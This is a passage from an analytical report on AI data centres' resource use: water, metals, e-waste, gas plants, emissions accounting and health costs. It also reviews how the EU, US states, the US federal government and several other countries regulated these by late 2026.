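In The Dalles, a city of 16,000 in Oregon, Google's data centres used 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) in 2021, roughly a quarter of the city's water and a far higher share than in Fayette County. The figures became public only after a legal fight. Fortune reports that the city had sued a local newspaper to keep them secret, and that Google paid for the case. The figures show that the city depends heavily on one customer limiting its water use, but they don't show that the city has run out of water.

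Chile is a clearer example of officials acting on the risk to an aquifer. In February 2024, an environmental court in Santiago partly reversed the permit for a data centre that Google planned in Cerrillos, on the edge of the capital. The court wanted the assessment to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google later dropped the original design and said it would start again with air cooling. It never built the water-cooled version, so although regulators took the forecast seriously, the case doesn't document any actual loss of groundwater.

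### Other users of the same water

Comparing a data centre with other local water users gives a better sense of scale than a national percentage. Manganiello (2026), policy director of the conservation group Chattahoochee Riverkeeper, makes this comparison for Project Sail, a proposed 910-megawatt data centre in Coweta County, Georgia, that would consume 4 million gallons a day. This is the same amount as about 56 irrigated fields of 80 acres, each consuming about 71,000 gallons a day averaged over the year. Plant McDonough, a gas-fired power station near Atlanta, consumes 7.5 million gallons a day and can generate 2,530 megawatts.

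If a plant like McDonough supplied all of Project Sail's power, generating that power would use about 2.7 million gallons of water a day, or somewhat more if the plant usually runs below full capacity. Project Sail could then evaporate more water on site than is used to generate its power, the reverse of the national pattern. The same may be true of other data centres that rely heavily on evaporative cooling and get their power from efficient gas plants.

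These plans may change. WABE's *Data centers use a lot of water* gives Project Sail's maximum as 9 million gallons a day. According to Georgia Water Planning's presentation, developers have since scaled back many of the multi-million-gallon requests around Atlanta.

Data centres around Phoenix use far less water than the area's golf courses. The advocacy group Ceres estimates that the data centres use 385 million gallons (1.5 billion litres) a year for cooling and will use 3.7 billion gallons (14 billion litres) once developers finish all the planned ones, according to The Blackshear Times. Golf courses in the same county use about 110 billion litres. Today's data centres use just over 1% as much as that, and the planned total would be about 13%. The New York Times article says data centres worsened the droughts that led some Phoenix homebuilders to stop work, but at their present use they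 can have played only a small part. A tenfold increase would still matter in a desert, especially if the golf courses don't cut back.

### When "depletion" is the right word

Depletion means people take water from a source faster than nature replaces it, so less remains each year. Groundwater is the clearest case. Pumping lowers the water table, first around the well and then more widely, and shallow wells nearby can go dry. If rain restores the level every winter, the aquifer isn't being depleted, even if water runs short in August.

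Few data centres pump their own groundwater. Most buy water from a utility, so they contribute to groundwater depletion mainly when the utility relies on an overdrawn aquifer. A data centre can also contribute through the power plants that supply its electricity, but tracing that water to a particular source is much harder.

Suppose rain adds 10 billion litres a year to an aquifer, and farms and towns pump 9.6 billion. A data centre then starts using 0.5 billion, which raises total pumping to 10.1 billion, so the aquifer loses 0.1 billion litres a year. The data centre accounts for only about 5% of the pumping, yet the aquifer would be stable without it. It would also be stable if the other users cut back by about 1%. It is therefore true both that the data centre tipped the aquifer into depletion and that it is a minor user. Who should cut back is a question of water rights and of what each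 use is worth, which can't be settled by measuring the pumping.

"Shortage" is a better word than "depletion" when a river or rain-fed reservoir runs low in a dry year and later recovers. It also fits Newton County's forecast deficit, where the concern is that demand will outgrow what the reservoir and treatment works can provide. It would be depletion if rising withdrawals left a reservoir lower at the end of each wet season than at the end of the previous one.

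The figures above for Georgia, Oregon, Arizona and Chile support the claim that some data centres take a large share of a local supply, and that their summer demand can exceed what a utility has to spare. None of them establishes that a data centre is depleting a source. That would require several years of water levels, an estimate of natural recharge, and the data centre's share of the pumping after allowing for drought.

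## Minerals, electronic waste, fuels and emissions

Metal ore, unlike most water supplies, is a finite stock, so it is a resource that AI could deplete in the strictest sense.

### Metals

A standard rack server weighs about 15.8 kg, most of it iron and steel. Schön and colleagues list some of the other metals:

| Metal | Grams per server | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 1,420 | Case and heat sinks |
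| Copper | 1,000 | Wiring, circuit boards and heat sinks |
| Tin | 60 | Solder |
| Tungsten | 10 | Electrical connections |
| Rare earths | 0.7–5 | Hard-disk magnets |
| Gold | 1.2 | Connectors and circuit boards |
| Tantalum | 0.3 | Capacitors |

AI servers contain more metal than conventional servers. They need extra copper to carry higher currents, many have copper or aluminium plates that transfer heat from the chips to a liquid, and their fans and pumps often use rare-earth magnets. Manufacturers keep the designs secret, so the difference is hard to estimate. Schön and colleagues found little data on the materials in AI data centres and did not estimate AI's share of world demand for them.

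AI servers alone are not going to exhaust the world's copper, as a rough calculation shows. In their central case, Smith and colleagues project nearly 19 million AI servers in the United States by 2030. If each contained 10 kg of copper, ten times as much as a standard server, they would hold 190,000 tonnes. The world's mines produce more than 20 million tonnes a year, so several years of server purchases would take less than 1% of one year's output. Cables, transformers and new power lines would add to this, perhaps by a lot.

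Shortages are much more likely than depletion. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a report for the United Nations University (Aczel, Chamanara et al., 2026), notes that gallium, which goes into some of the semiconductors in AI hardware, comes mainly from refineries that process bauxite for aluminium. A refinery earns most of its money from aluminium, so it won't process more bauxite just because gallium has become expensive. Supply can therefore stay tight for years while plenty of gallium remains in the ore. The IEA warns that some of the electrical equipment in AI data centres depends on materials from a few producers, notably in China, and that trade restrictions have already affected minerals for advanced power electronics. Depletion would be permanent, but a shortage of this kind ends when a government lifts its restrictions or another country starts production.

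Depletion usually has effects long before a metal runs out, because miners use the richest ore first and then have to crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Schön and colleagues report falling ore grades for gold, whose mining emits more than 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Servers can be only a small part of the cause of this decline. At 1.2 grams of gold per server, 19 million servers would hold about 23 tonnes, while mines produce over 3,000 tonnes a year.

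Mining can also do serious harm even when the metal is plentiful. In Bangka Belitung, an Indonesian province that produces much of the world's tin, studies have linked mining to poorer water quality and dying coral. The evidence for such local damage is much stronger than the evidence that AI is using up any metal.

### Electronic waste

AI infrastructure could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, according to Aczel and colleagues. Their own calculations concern electricity, so this figure is background to their report. Any such estimate depends heavily on how long servers last and whether anyone reuses them. If the number of servers stays constant:

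waste per year = weight of all servers in use ÷ years each server lasts

If the 19 million American AI servers weighed 100 kg each, over six times as much as a standard server, they would weigh 1.9 million tonnes in total.

| Working life | Waste per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Three years | 633,000 |
| Five years | 380,000 |
| Five years, then three with a second owner | 238,000 |

The last row assumes that the second owner would otherwise have bought a new server. If not, reuse only delays the waste.

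The actual total for American AI servers in 2030 would be lower than these figures, because the machines retiring then date from years when companies bought fewer. Other countries' servers would add to the total, as would racks, batteries and cooling equipment. But reaching 2.5 million tonnes a year would require 125 million servers of this weight in use, each lasting five years. The 2.5 million tonnes is therefore safer to treat as a ceiling than as a forecast.

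Recyclers can recover much of the copper and gold in electronic waste, which reduces the need for new ore. If the waste is not treated properly, its lead, cadmium and mercury can contaminate soil and water. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), the press release for the United Nations University report, warns that low-income countries with limited safeguards process much of this waste.

### Gas plants beside data centres

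Data centres will use more fuel than metal. In the IEA's full 2026 report, Spencer and colleagues expect gas-fired generation for data centres to more than double to about 340 TWh by 2030, or around 30% of their electricity. At 40% efficiency, that would require roughly 85 billion cubic metres of gas a year, about 2% of the more than 4,000 billion the world burns. AI will deplete gas slightly faster, but the carbon dioxide emissions are a bigger problem than the depletion.

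Power plants that supply the grid will burn most of this gas. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants may also power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Developers build these plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

That much generating capacity can serve only about 9 to 20 gigawatts of demand, because each site needs spare turbines. Gas turbines are available 85 to 95% of the time, while data centres typically aim for at least 99.999%. The estimate is far below the more than 100 gigawatts that developers have announced or started. Spencer and colleagues stress that the outcome is uncertain. Buyers can wait five years or more for a turbine.

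Some developers say they plan to rely on on-site gas turbines only until they get a grid connection, then keep them as backup. This has partly happened at a data centre in Tennessee, which started with more than 400 megawatts of turbines and cut back once it had a 150-megawatt grid connection and batteries.

A company that has paid for on-site gas turbines has a reason to keep using them after its data centre connects to the grid. Spencer and colleagues calculate that on-site gas power costs more than grid power in much of the United States when construction is included. Once the plant is built, fuel costs about $34 per megawatt-hour, with gas at $4 per million British thermal units and turbines that are 40% efficient. Upkeep adds about $5 if a 1-gigawatt data centre has 1.5 gigawatts of turbines. Grid power for large industrial customers costs around $60 in the cheapest states, so the owner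 would save money by continuing to burn gas. A long-term gas contract or a loan on the plant would strengthen that incentive, and turbines can run for decades.

A 1-gigawatt data centre running at 70% of its capacity uses about 6.1 TWh a year. Generating this on site would release roughly 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at about half a kilogram per kWh. The turbines would emit about 9 million tonnes in total if they were switched to backup use after three years, and about 77 million if they ran for 25 years.

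Electricity demand from data centres can also keep fossil fuel plants running longer. Aczel and colleagues report that the owners of Clover Power Station, a coal plant in Virginia, have postponed its retirement until 2045 as expanding data centres increase demand.

### Carbon, water and land

The IEA projects that data centres' emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. That would be roughly 1% of what the world now emits from fossil fuels. Data centres alone would not determine the future of the climate, but their emissions would be rising while governments are trying to reduce the total.

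Chip factories add to this. Google's own study of its AI chips, which Schön and colleagues cite, puts the emissions from making and transporting one chip at 208 to 585 kg. Even at the upper value, the 19 million accelerators in the 2030 shipment forecast would account for only about 11 million tonnes. (The rest of the server would add more, and the study isn't an independent audit.)

Aczel and colleagues expect higher emissions, and sooner. They estimate 189 million tonnes for 2025 and 399 million for 2030. Their method is to multiply data centres' electricity use by the average carbon, water and land footprint of a kilowatt-hour worldwide:

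| Footprint of data centres' electricity | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon (million tonnes) | 189 | 399 |
| Water (trillion litres) | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| Land (square kilometres) | 6,900 | 14,500 |

Both carbon figures work out at about 422 grams per kWh, so the 2030 estimate assumes that the world's electricity gets no cleaner in five years. That assumption probably explains much of the difference from the IEA's projection.

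Using world averages probably also makes the global totals for water and land too high. Nearly half of the world's data centres are in the United States, where the carbon footprint of electricity is 18% below the global average and the water and land footprints are much further below it. The water figure comes to about 10 litres per kWh, three times the American average that Li and colleagues use. Evaporation from hydropower reservoirs probably accounts for much of the gap.

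The comparisons in the report make the totals sound larger still. Aczel and colleagues equate the water footprint in 2030 to the basic domestic needs of 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa, assuming only 20 litres per person per day. At the 379 litres that Georgia's planners allow for all purposes, the same water would supply about 67 million people. The land footprint, which includes mines, reservoirs and power plants, is about 0.01% of the world's land. Some of that land has other uses too, such as growing crops between wind turbines.

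The report finds that cutting one footprint can increase another. Replacing coal with bioenergy reduces carbon by 72% on average, but takes more than 30 times as much water and 100 times as much land. Brazil's electricity, which comes largely from hydropower, has a carbon footprint 77% below the world average, but its water and land footprints are nearly three times the average. Bioenergy is an extreme case, though. Solar and wind power need very little water, so clean electricity does not merely move the damage elsewhere.

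Kaveh Madani, who led the work, says in the press release that it is "not a case against artificial intelligence". Fengqi You, a Cornell University engineer who wasn't involved, argues in WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* that its value comes from bringing these impacts together. That seems right, because the totals are too rough to show that AI is depleting land or water in any particular place.

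### Two ways to count a company's emissions

A technology company can truthfully report two very different figures for the emissions from its electricity. Location-based accounting multiplies the electricity the company uses by the average emissions per unit of electricity on the local grid. Market-based accounting uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, wherever the power plant is.

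Suppose a data centre uses 12 million kWh a year on a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh. Its location-based emissions are 4,800 tonnes. If the company has a contract for 9 million kWh of wind power, market-based accounting counts only the remaining 3 million kWh, which gives 1,200 tonnes. If it contracts for all 12 million, the figure falls to zero, though the data centre still draws power from the same grid.

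Google used 94 grams per kWh to calculate the emissions of its median prompt, a figure that takes account of its clean electricity purchases. The figures from Aczel and colleagues imply about 346 grams per kWh for the average American grid. If all Google's data centres were in the United States and used average electricity, its location-based figure, which ignores those purchases, would be nearly four times as high.

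Neither method measures how much a company has changed the world's emissions. If its contract gets a new wind farm built, the company has helped to cut emissions, but the location-based figure largely omits that cut. If the wind farm already existed and would have sold its power anyway, the contract lowers the company's market-based figure without reducing emissions.

A company can buy enough solar power to match its annual electricity use and still run on gas every night. Google and Microsoft aim to match their use with low-emissions electricity hour by hour by 2030. The IEA finds that a mix of wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80% of hours for about the same cost as annual matching, but getting close to 100% usually costs more.

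Data-centre companies have signed renewable contracts equal to almost half of their current electricity use, so these contracts greatly affect the industry's reported emissions. Regulators need the location-based figure to find out how much pollution a data centre's electricity causes, and the market-based figure to find out what the company is paying for.

### The health costs of air pollution

Buying wind power in another state doesn't help people who live downwind of the coal plant that supplies a data centre. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, estimated what this pollution costs the American public. They used location-based accounting and worked in four steps:

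1. They divided national estimates of data centres' electricity use among 14 grid regions.
2. They worked out data centres' share of each region's electricity and attributed the same share of its power-plant pollution to them.
3. They added pollution from the data centres' backup generators, most of which burn diesel, assuming that these emit 10% of what their permits allow.
4. They used COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency, to estimate where the pollution goes, how many people it harms and what that harm is worth in money.

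The projected health cost for 2028 is $11.7 billion a year if data centres grow slowly and $20.9 billion if they grow fast, up from $6.7 billion in 2023. The fast-growth case includes about 1,300 early deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. Power plants account for over 90% of the cost. In 2023, households in the worst-affected county bore about seven times the national average. Several of the most affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

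The two published figures are midpoints, so they understate the uncertainty. The total ranges from $8.9 billion to $25.9 billion, depending on how harmful the pollution is estimated to be. It also depends heavily on how fast data centres grow. Both midpoints equal about 3.6 cents per kWh, and at that rate the 464 TWh that Smith and colleagues now expect for 2028 would bring the total to roughly $17 billion.

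COBRA's pollution forecasts reflect the rules in force in May 2018. Power plants may be cleaner than forecast, or dirtier if recent federal rollbacks raise emissions, as Environmental Protection Network's *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers* argues. The study also leaves out chip factories and doesn't model the new on-site gas plants separately. A screening model can give a reasonable national estimate, but it can't show that a particular data centre made someone ill.

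This is one of the few uncounted costs of data centres that has a dollar estimate. In both growth cases, the harm to health equals about 42% of what data centres would pay for their electricity. Charging them for it would give them a strong reason to choose cleaner power, but it might not stop many from being built, since even $20.9 billion is only about 5% of what five technology companies invested in 2025. The estimate covers all data centres, not just AI, and equals about 3.5% of the health damage from all the fuel that American power plants, factories and buildings burn.

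Companies could reduce the harm by moving some of their computing to data centres whose pollution affects fewer people. Han and colleagues simulated this for one technology company's 13 American sites. Choosing sites only by carbon emissions cut carbon by 7% but raised health costs by 3%. Choosing sites only by health effects cut health costs by 26% and carbon by 1%.

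## What the law required at the end of 2026

Bashir and colleagues listed limited regulatory oversight among the four drivers of generative AI's growth. A government can oversee AI's use of resources by making companies disclose what they use, limiting what they use or emit, giving someone the power to refuse a site, and punishing companies that break the rules. It may be strict about one of these and lax about the rest.

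By the end of 2026, the EU required far more disclosure than it had in 2024, but officials kept most of the figures confidential. The US federal government was loosening its rules while many states and towns were tightening theirs. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven jurisdictions and found none that required companies to publish how much energy inference uses.

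### Energy records for AI models in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers "general-purpose" AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation that includes the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If they don't know the figure, they can estimate it from the computing resources they used. The duty applies to any such model that companies offer in the EU, wherever they trained it.

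The EU amended the act in July 2026 to make it simpler to apply, but kept the energy requirement, as a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke shows (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The act doesn't say what counts as the energy a model consumes. The phrase could refer to the energy used in the final training run, in all of the model's development or over years of use. It appears in a list about the development process, so Ebert and colleagues take it to mean the energy used in training.

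A code of practice, which most major AI companies have signed, fills in some of the detail. Its *Model Documentation Form* has two relevant entries:

- **Energy used for training**, in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures. Developers can enter "N/A" if a cloud or hardware company hasn't given them the information they need for an estimate, but they should then specify what is missing.
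- **Computation used for inference**, as a number of calculations. Developers measure or estimate this for a task they describe themselves, such as generating 100,000 tokens.

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 310 GWh, would go on the form as 310,000 megawatt-hours. The form has no separate entry for experiments and failed runs, which took most of the computing time for Olmo 3. The inference entry is even less informative, because the same number of calculations can take very different amounts of electricity, depending on the hardware and on batching. The form also has no entry for the number of requests people make, so nobody could use it to work out a chatbot's total electricity use.

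Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can show that it complies with the act in another way. Ebert and colleagues point out that the legal basis for the inference entry is uncertain, because the part of the act it relies on concerns only development.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, and national regulators receive these figures only if the AI Office asks for them, and must then keep them confidential. Businesses that build products on a model don't receive them. A hospital choosing between two models therefore can't use the documentation to find out which uses less energy.

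The act exempts many openly released models from this documentation, but not those that pose a "systemic risk", as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* explains. The developers of Olmo 3 would probably owe regulators no energy figure, even though they published one of the fullest records of any model's energy use. A company can comply without publishing anything if it keeps a confidential form.

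Since 2 August 2026, the act has allowed the AI Office to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July amendments also gave the office sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). But the office can penalise a company only for failing to document its energy use, because the act doesn't limit how much energy a model may use.

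### Data-centre reporting in the EU

A separate law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, requires anyone who runs a data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report its energy and water use to a European database every year. That threshold is low, since a 100-megawatt data centre is 200 times that size. Data centres used for defence or civil protection are exempt. Operators don't have to report AI separately from other computing.

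In *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found that only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported, which implies that roughly 1,400 had not. The Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable.

The public can see national totals on a European Commission dashboard, but not the figures for any one site. Schmidt and Joyner traced this secrecy to early 2024, when Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope each proposed the same article making information on individual data centres confidential. The Commission added it to the regulation almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the confidentiality rule may breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives people a right to environmental information.

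The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Sources close to the matter told Schmidt and Joyner that officials feared operators would stop reporting if the figures became public. That fear is less persuasive because secrecy has not produced good compliance. Thirty-five members of the European Parliament have since asked the Commission to delete the article, according to E&E News' *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers*.

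Some of this will change if a new labelling scheme takes effect. The Commission put it forward on 21 September 2026, and Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to object (The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026)). Each data centre above the threshold would get a public label, like those on refrigerators, with one grade for PUE and another for WUE. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, under which the first labels would appear by 15 August 2027:

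| Measure | Grade A (best) | Grade G (worst) |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.15 or less | above 1.90 |
| WUE, in litres per kWh | 0.10 or less | above 1.00 |

A data centre with Google's average figures would get an A for energy, with a PUE of 1.09, and a G for water, with a WUE of 1.15. Its WUE under the draft could be even higher, because the draft counts all the fresh water a site takes in. A dry town could not learn about this water use from the PUE alone.

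However, both grades are ratios and don't depend on a site's total use. Take the earlier example of a data centre whose computing equipment uses 10 million kWh and whose overhead takes another 2 million, for a PUE of 1.2. There are two ways it might change:

- The operator installs more efficient servers that need only 8 million kWh, and the overhead stays the same. The site saves 2 million kWh, but its PUE gets worse, rising to 1.25.
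- The operator doubles the computing to 20 million kWh, and the overhead rises to 3 million. The site uses 92% more electricity, but its PUE improves to 1.15 and earns an A.

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026), in *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI*, call a stronger version of this problem the "efficiency paradox". They argue that operators can keep improving their scores only by refitting data centres to make them larger, which strains local power and water supplies. They want operators to report the trade-offs between the two scores, compare their savings with a baseline that accounts for water stress, and track whether the savings last.

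The argument about motives rests on an illustrative example. Operators can also improve cooling without expanding, and demand for AI gives them a much bigger reason to expand than a better label does. But publishing each site's total electricity and water use next to its grades would address the part of the problem that is certain.

The label would not force an inefficient data centre to improve. The European Commission was considering minimum standards that could, but it was consulting on them until 14 December and planned to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

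At the same time, the EU wants more data centres. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple capacity in five to seven years by making data centres easier to build, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. National and local authorities would still handle the permits, but a separate draft law from December 2025 would set firm deadlines for environmental assessments and limit public consultation to 90 days. In late November 2026, Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* reported on a leaked draft of a voluntary agreement to speed up expansion.

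### Federal rules in the United States

Three old laws provide most of the federal oversight of data centres, and each covers less than people might expect:

- The Clean Air Act requires permits for large sources of air pollution, which can include a data centre's gas turbines and diesel generators. It doesn't limit how much electricity a site takes from the grid.
- The Clean Water Act covers pollution and the filling of wetlands. States, not the federal government, decide how much water a user may take.
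- The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study environmental effects before they approve or fund a project. They can still approve a harmful one, and a data centre on private land that needs no federal decision avoids the study altogether.

Ebert and colleagues class federal disclosure on AI's environmental impact as voluntary.

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has sought to speed up construction and loosen environmental rules. The Environmental Protection Network, an advocacy group, counts at least 30 federal actions that could raise health risks from pollution, weaken protections or shift costs to the public. Seventeen cite AI or data centres, and the other 13 affect data centres through wider rules on power plants, pollution or enforcement. The count includes proposals as well as finished changes.

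In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended exempting data-centre work from NEPA studies where the work doesn't normally have a significant environmental effect. It recommended wider use of FAST-41, a fast-track permitting process (Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025)). It also recommended a nationwide Clean Water Act permit, which would let developers build without first notifying the public about the effects on local water, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump's AI Action Plan Waives Federal Environmental Rules*.

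The plan has no legal force by itself. However, Executive Order 14318, which President Trump signed the same month, requires federal agencies to speed up permits for large projects, including AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The order also revoked an order by President Biden that had linked AI data centres on federal land to new clean power.

In May 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed letting companies start building the non-polluting parts of a data centre or gas plant, such as cement pads and wiring, before getting an air permit (Truthout's *Trump's EPA Wants to Fast-Track Construction of Gas Plants, Data Centers*). A company would still need the permit before installing its turbines, but regulators might find it harder to refuse the permit after the company had spent millions of dollars on the site.

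The House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The bill would change NEPA further by reducing the number of federal decisions that require an environmental study. A Maine Democrat co-sponsored it, so support for faster permits extends beyond the president's party.

The government can also weaken a rule by enforcing it less. According to the Environmental Protection Network, the EPA has told its staff to use more restraint in some energy cases, and the Justice Department filed 16 civil complaints in cases the EPA had referred to it, a record low. The department is also seeking more power to end lawsuits that citizens bring under the Clean Air Act, which matter most when the government is reluctant to sue.

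The network opposes these policies and acknowledges that no study has calculated their combined effect on health. There is little doubt about the direction of policy, though, since the EPA counts more flexible air rules for AI data centres as progress in its plans for 2027.

The administration has been tougher on the industry over costs. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) describes a "new rule" that large technology companies must fund the power and grid upgrades they need. The main evidence for this rule is that companies have committed to follow it. A household can't rely on such a promise as it can on an approved electricity rate, and state regulators set most of those rates.

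### State laws on power, water and bills

States also allocate water and issue many pollution permits, so their laws can reach much of what federal law leaves out. Several states passed such laws in 2025:

- **Texas** passed Senate Bill 6, which covers new electricity customers of 75 megawatts or more. They have to pay for studies of their grid connection, disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state, and accept being cut off in a grid emergency.
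- **Oregon** passed the POWER Act, which told regulators to put data centres and similar users above 20 megawatts in their own price class. They pay for the grid costs they cause, under contracts of at least ten years.
- **Minnesota** required an early state review of water supplies for data centres that would use more than 100 million gallons (379 million litres) a year.

The Texas law targets the duplicate requests that inflate demand forecasts, and the Oregon law addresses the risk that other customers pay for data centres that use less power than expected. Neither limits how much electricity a data centre can use over a year. Minnesota's threshold is high for a water rule, and the median data centre in the Pacific Institute's dataset, which withdraws about 44 million gallons a year, would fall well below it.

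State pauses on construction, such as those in New York and Texas, are stricter but temporary. In most places, a town or county still decides on each site.

States have done less about AI models. A California law that took effect in January 2026, AB 2013, makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Ebert and colleagues note that it doesn't require them to disclose how much energy or computing they use. Requiring both would have added little work for developers, who need similar information for the EU.

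President Trump's executive order of December 2025 can't repeal state laws, but it called for a national law to override state AI rules that conflict with federal policy. The proposed law was meant to leave most state laws on data-centre infrastructure in place, so state rules on electricity prices and water are safer from this effort than rules on AI models would be.

### China, Japan and Germany

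China has mandatory efficiency standards for data centres but almost no public disclosure, so outsiders can't easily check whether data centres meet the standards. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan, launched in 2021, directs data centres that use a lot of energy to western regions with more energy resources. The government added a plan for green data centres in July 2024. Local officials must also approve the energy use of large projects before construction begins. Ebert and colleagues judge that China's environmental ambition is increasing, though the country still relies heavily on coal.

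Japan requires companies that use more than a certain amount of energy to report their use and their plans for improvement. Data centres have a target PUE of 1.4 by 2030, and the government can fine companies that don't comply. The target matches the best 15% of Japanese data centres in 2020, but it isn't very demanding, because data centres reporting to the EU already average 1.36, according to a technical report that Onitiu and colleagues cite.

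Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, as passed, required data centres opening from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years. The EU-wide rules so far only require operators to report their PUE.

Ebert and colleagues place Singapore, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates close to Japan because these countries combine binding economy-wide rules with voluntary guidance for data centres. They place Britain and Canada nearer to the United States. They worry that companies will run their models in countries with weak disclosure rules and serve users everywhere else. Companies could do this for many AI tasks, but their choice of country also depends on access to power, chips and a grid connection, and disclosure costs little by comparison.

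### What became of the measures cited in 2024

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its climate disclosure rule in March 2024, the month Bashir and colleagues described. It suspended the rule in April after opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court a year later. Companies had never had to comply, although Ebert and colleagues describe this as a halt to enforcement. Even in force, the rule would have revealed little about AI, because it covered a company's overall climate risks and emissions and didn't require figures for each data centre or its water use.

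Senator Markey's 2024 bill would have ordered a study of AI's environmental impacts and created a system for companies to report them voluntarily. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A later draft on the U.S. Senate website, whose drafting number suggests it was written in 2026, still calls for greater transparency and accurate measures of AI's impact. Ebert and colleagues describe federal bills of this kind as largely symbolic.

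The Greenhouse Gas Protocol remains a private standard, so it binds companies only where a law or contract requires them to use it. In October 2025, the organisation behind it opened a consultation on stricter market-based accounting. The proposal would require companies to match their electricity use with clean power generated in the same hour, on a grid that could deliver it. A data centre that ran on gas every night could no longer report zero emissions by buying extra solar power during the day. The organisation planned to finish the new standard in 2027.

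A 2023 California law required companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to start reporting their emissions under the protocol in 2026. Business groups have challenged the law in court.

Of the four measures, only the EU AI Act now legally requires AI developers to record energy use. It still doesn't explicitly call for limits on emissions, an omission that Bashir and colleagues criticized. In December 2025, the European Parliament agreed to sharply reduce the scope of two broader laws on companies' sustainability reports and supply chains.

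### Rules for buildings and rules for models

Most laws regulate data centres as buildings, and Ebert and colleagues argue that this misses large differences between AI models. Two data centres can report the same figures while one runs a simple search system and the other runs reasoning models that use far more energy per request. In the tests they cite, reasoning models used 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning. Yang and Armour found a smaller factor of 3.7 when they switched reasoning on and off in the same models. Neither difference would show up in a data centre's PUE.

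Under one proposal, companies would publish the annual energy, water and carbon totals for each AI system, along with the number of requests, how energy use varies across them and the share of answers that come from stored results. The totals would be easy to compare, and the details would help outsiders check them. Companies would also disclose where they run their models and display an energy rating of one to five stars. Users would gain the right to turn off generative AI features they don't need.

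Companies might object that this would expose trade secrets. Ebert and colleagues reply that energy use depends on too many things, including the model's design, batching and cooling, for a competitor to infer any one of them from it. That argument is convincing for annual totals but less so for detailed figures on request volumes, which could reveal how well a product is selling even if they revealed nothing about its design.

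Şimşek similarly calls the present mix of voluntary disclosure, market-based measures and fragmented national rules inadequate, and discusses requiring companies to reserve some AI chips for independently certified public-interest projects.

The main reply is that data centres must already follow general environmental, water and utility law. A data centre's water use affects a river in the same way whether its servers run a reasoning model or store photographs. To protect the river or the people downwind of a power plant, a government therefore needs rules for the data centre and its power supply, and may not need resource-use figures for each AI request.

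The EU's carbon market, for example, limits emissions from power plants that supply data centres, although the law doesn't mention AI. Power plants must hand over an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the number of allowances issued falls over time. If a gas plant runs more to supply a data centre, it needs allowances that another company then can't use. Extra demand from AI should therefore mostly raise the price of allowances and have much less effect on total emissions, provided politicians don't respond by loosening the cap. The United States has no equivalent federal limit.

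General law also has weaknesses. An air permit limits what one turbine emits but not how many data centres a region's power plants supply. Water law may allow a utility to promise more water than an aquifer can sustain. Residents need information to use the law, but the EU keeps the figures they would need most, those for individual data centres, confidential.

A company choosing between two chatbots needs energy figures for each model to know which one uses less. Anyone carrying out the benefit–cost evaluation that Bashir and colleagues proposed would need them too. The EU's building reports can't provide these figures, and its model records are closed to the public.

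## Which rules have reduced resource use

To tell whether a rule saved electricity or water, researchers have to measure use before and after it took effect and estimate what use would have been without it. Many of the rules are too new for that. Two of the best-documented cases are a tariff in Ohio, after which developers dropped more than 80% of the power they had requested, and a pause in Dublin, during which Irish data centres' electricity use nearly doubled.

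### Disclosure in the EU

If disclosure rules reduce resource use, they do so indirectly. Customers can choose an efficient operator, residents can object to a site that uses too much water, and officials can set standards for the worst performers. All three groups need complete and accurate figures, and customers and residents need access to them.

The EU's reporting scheme started badly. At the end of January 2025, most countries had not finished reporting for 2023 and 21 had not passed the national rules that reporting required, according to Dietrich (2025), in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*. The Uptime Institute, a research firm, counted 80 Dutch data centres that had reported, while industry lists put the country's total at 128 or 296. (Those lists may include sites too small to report.)

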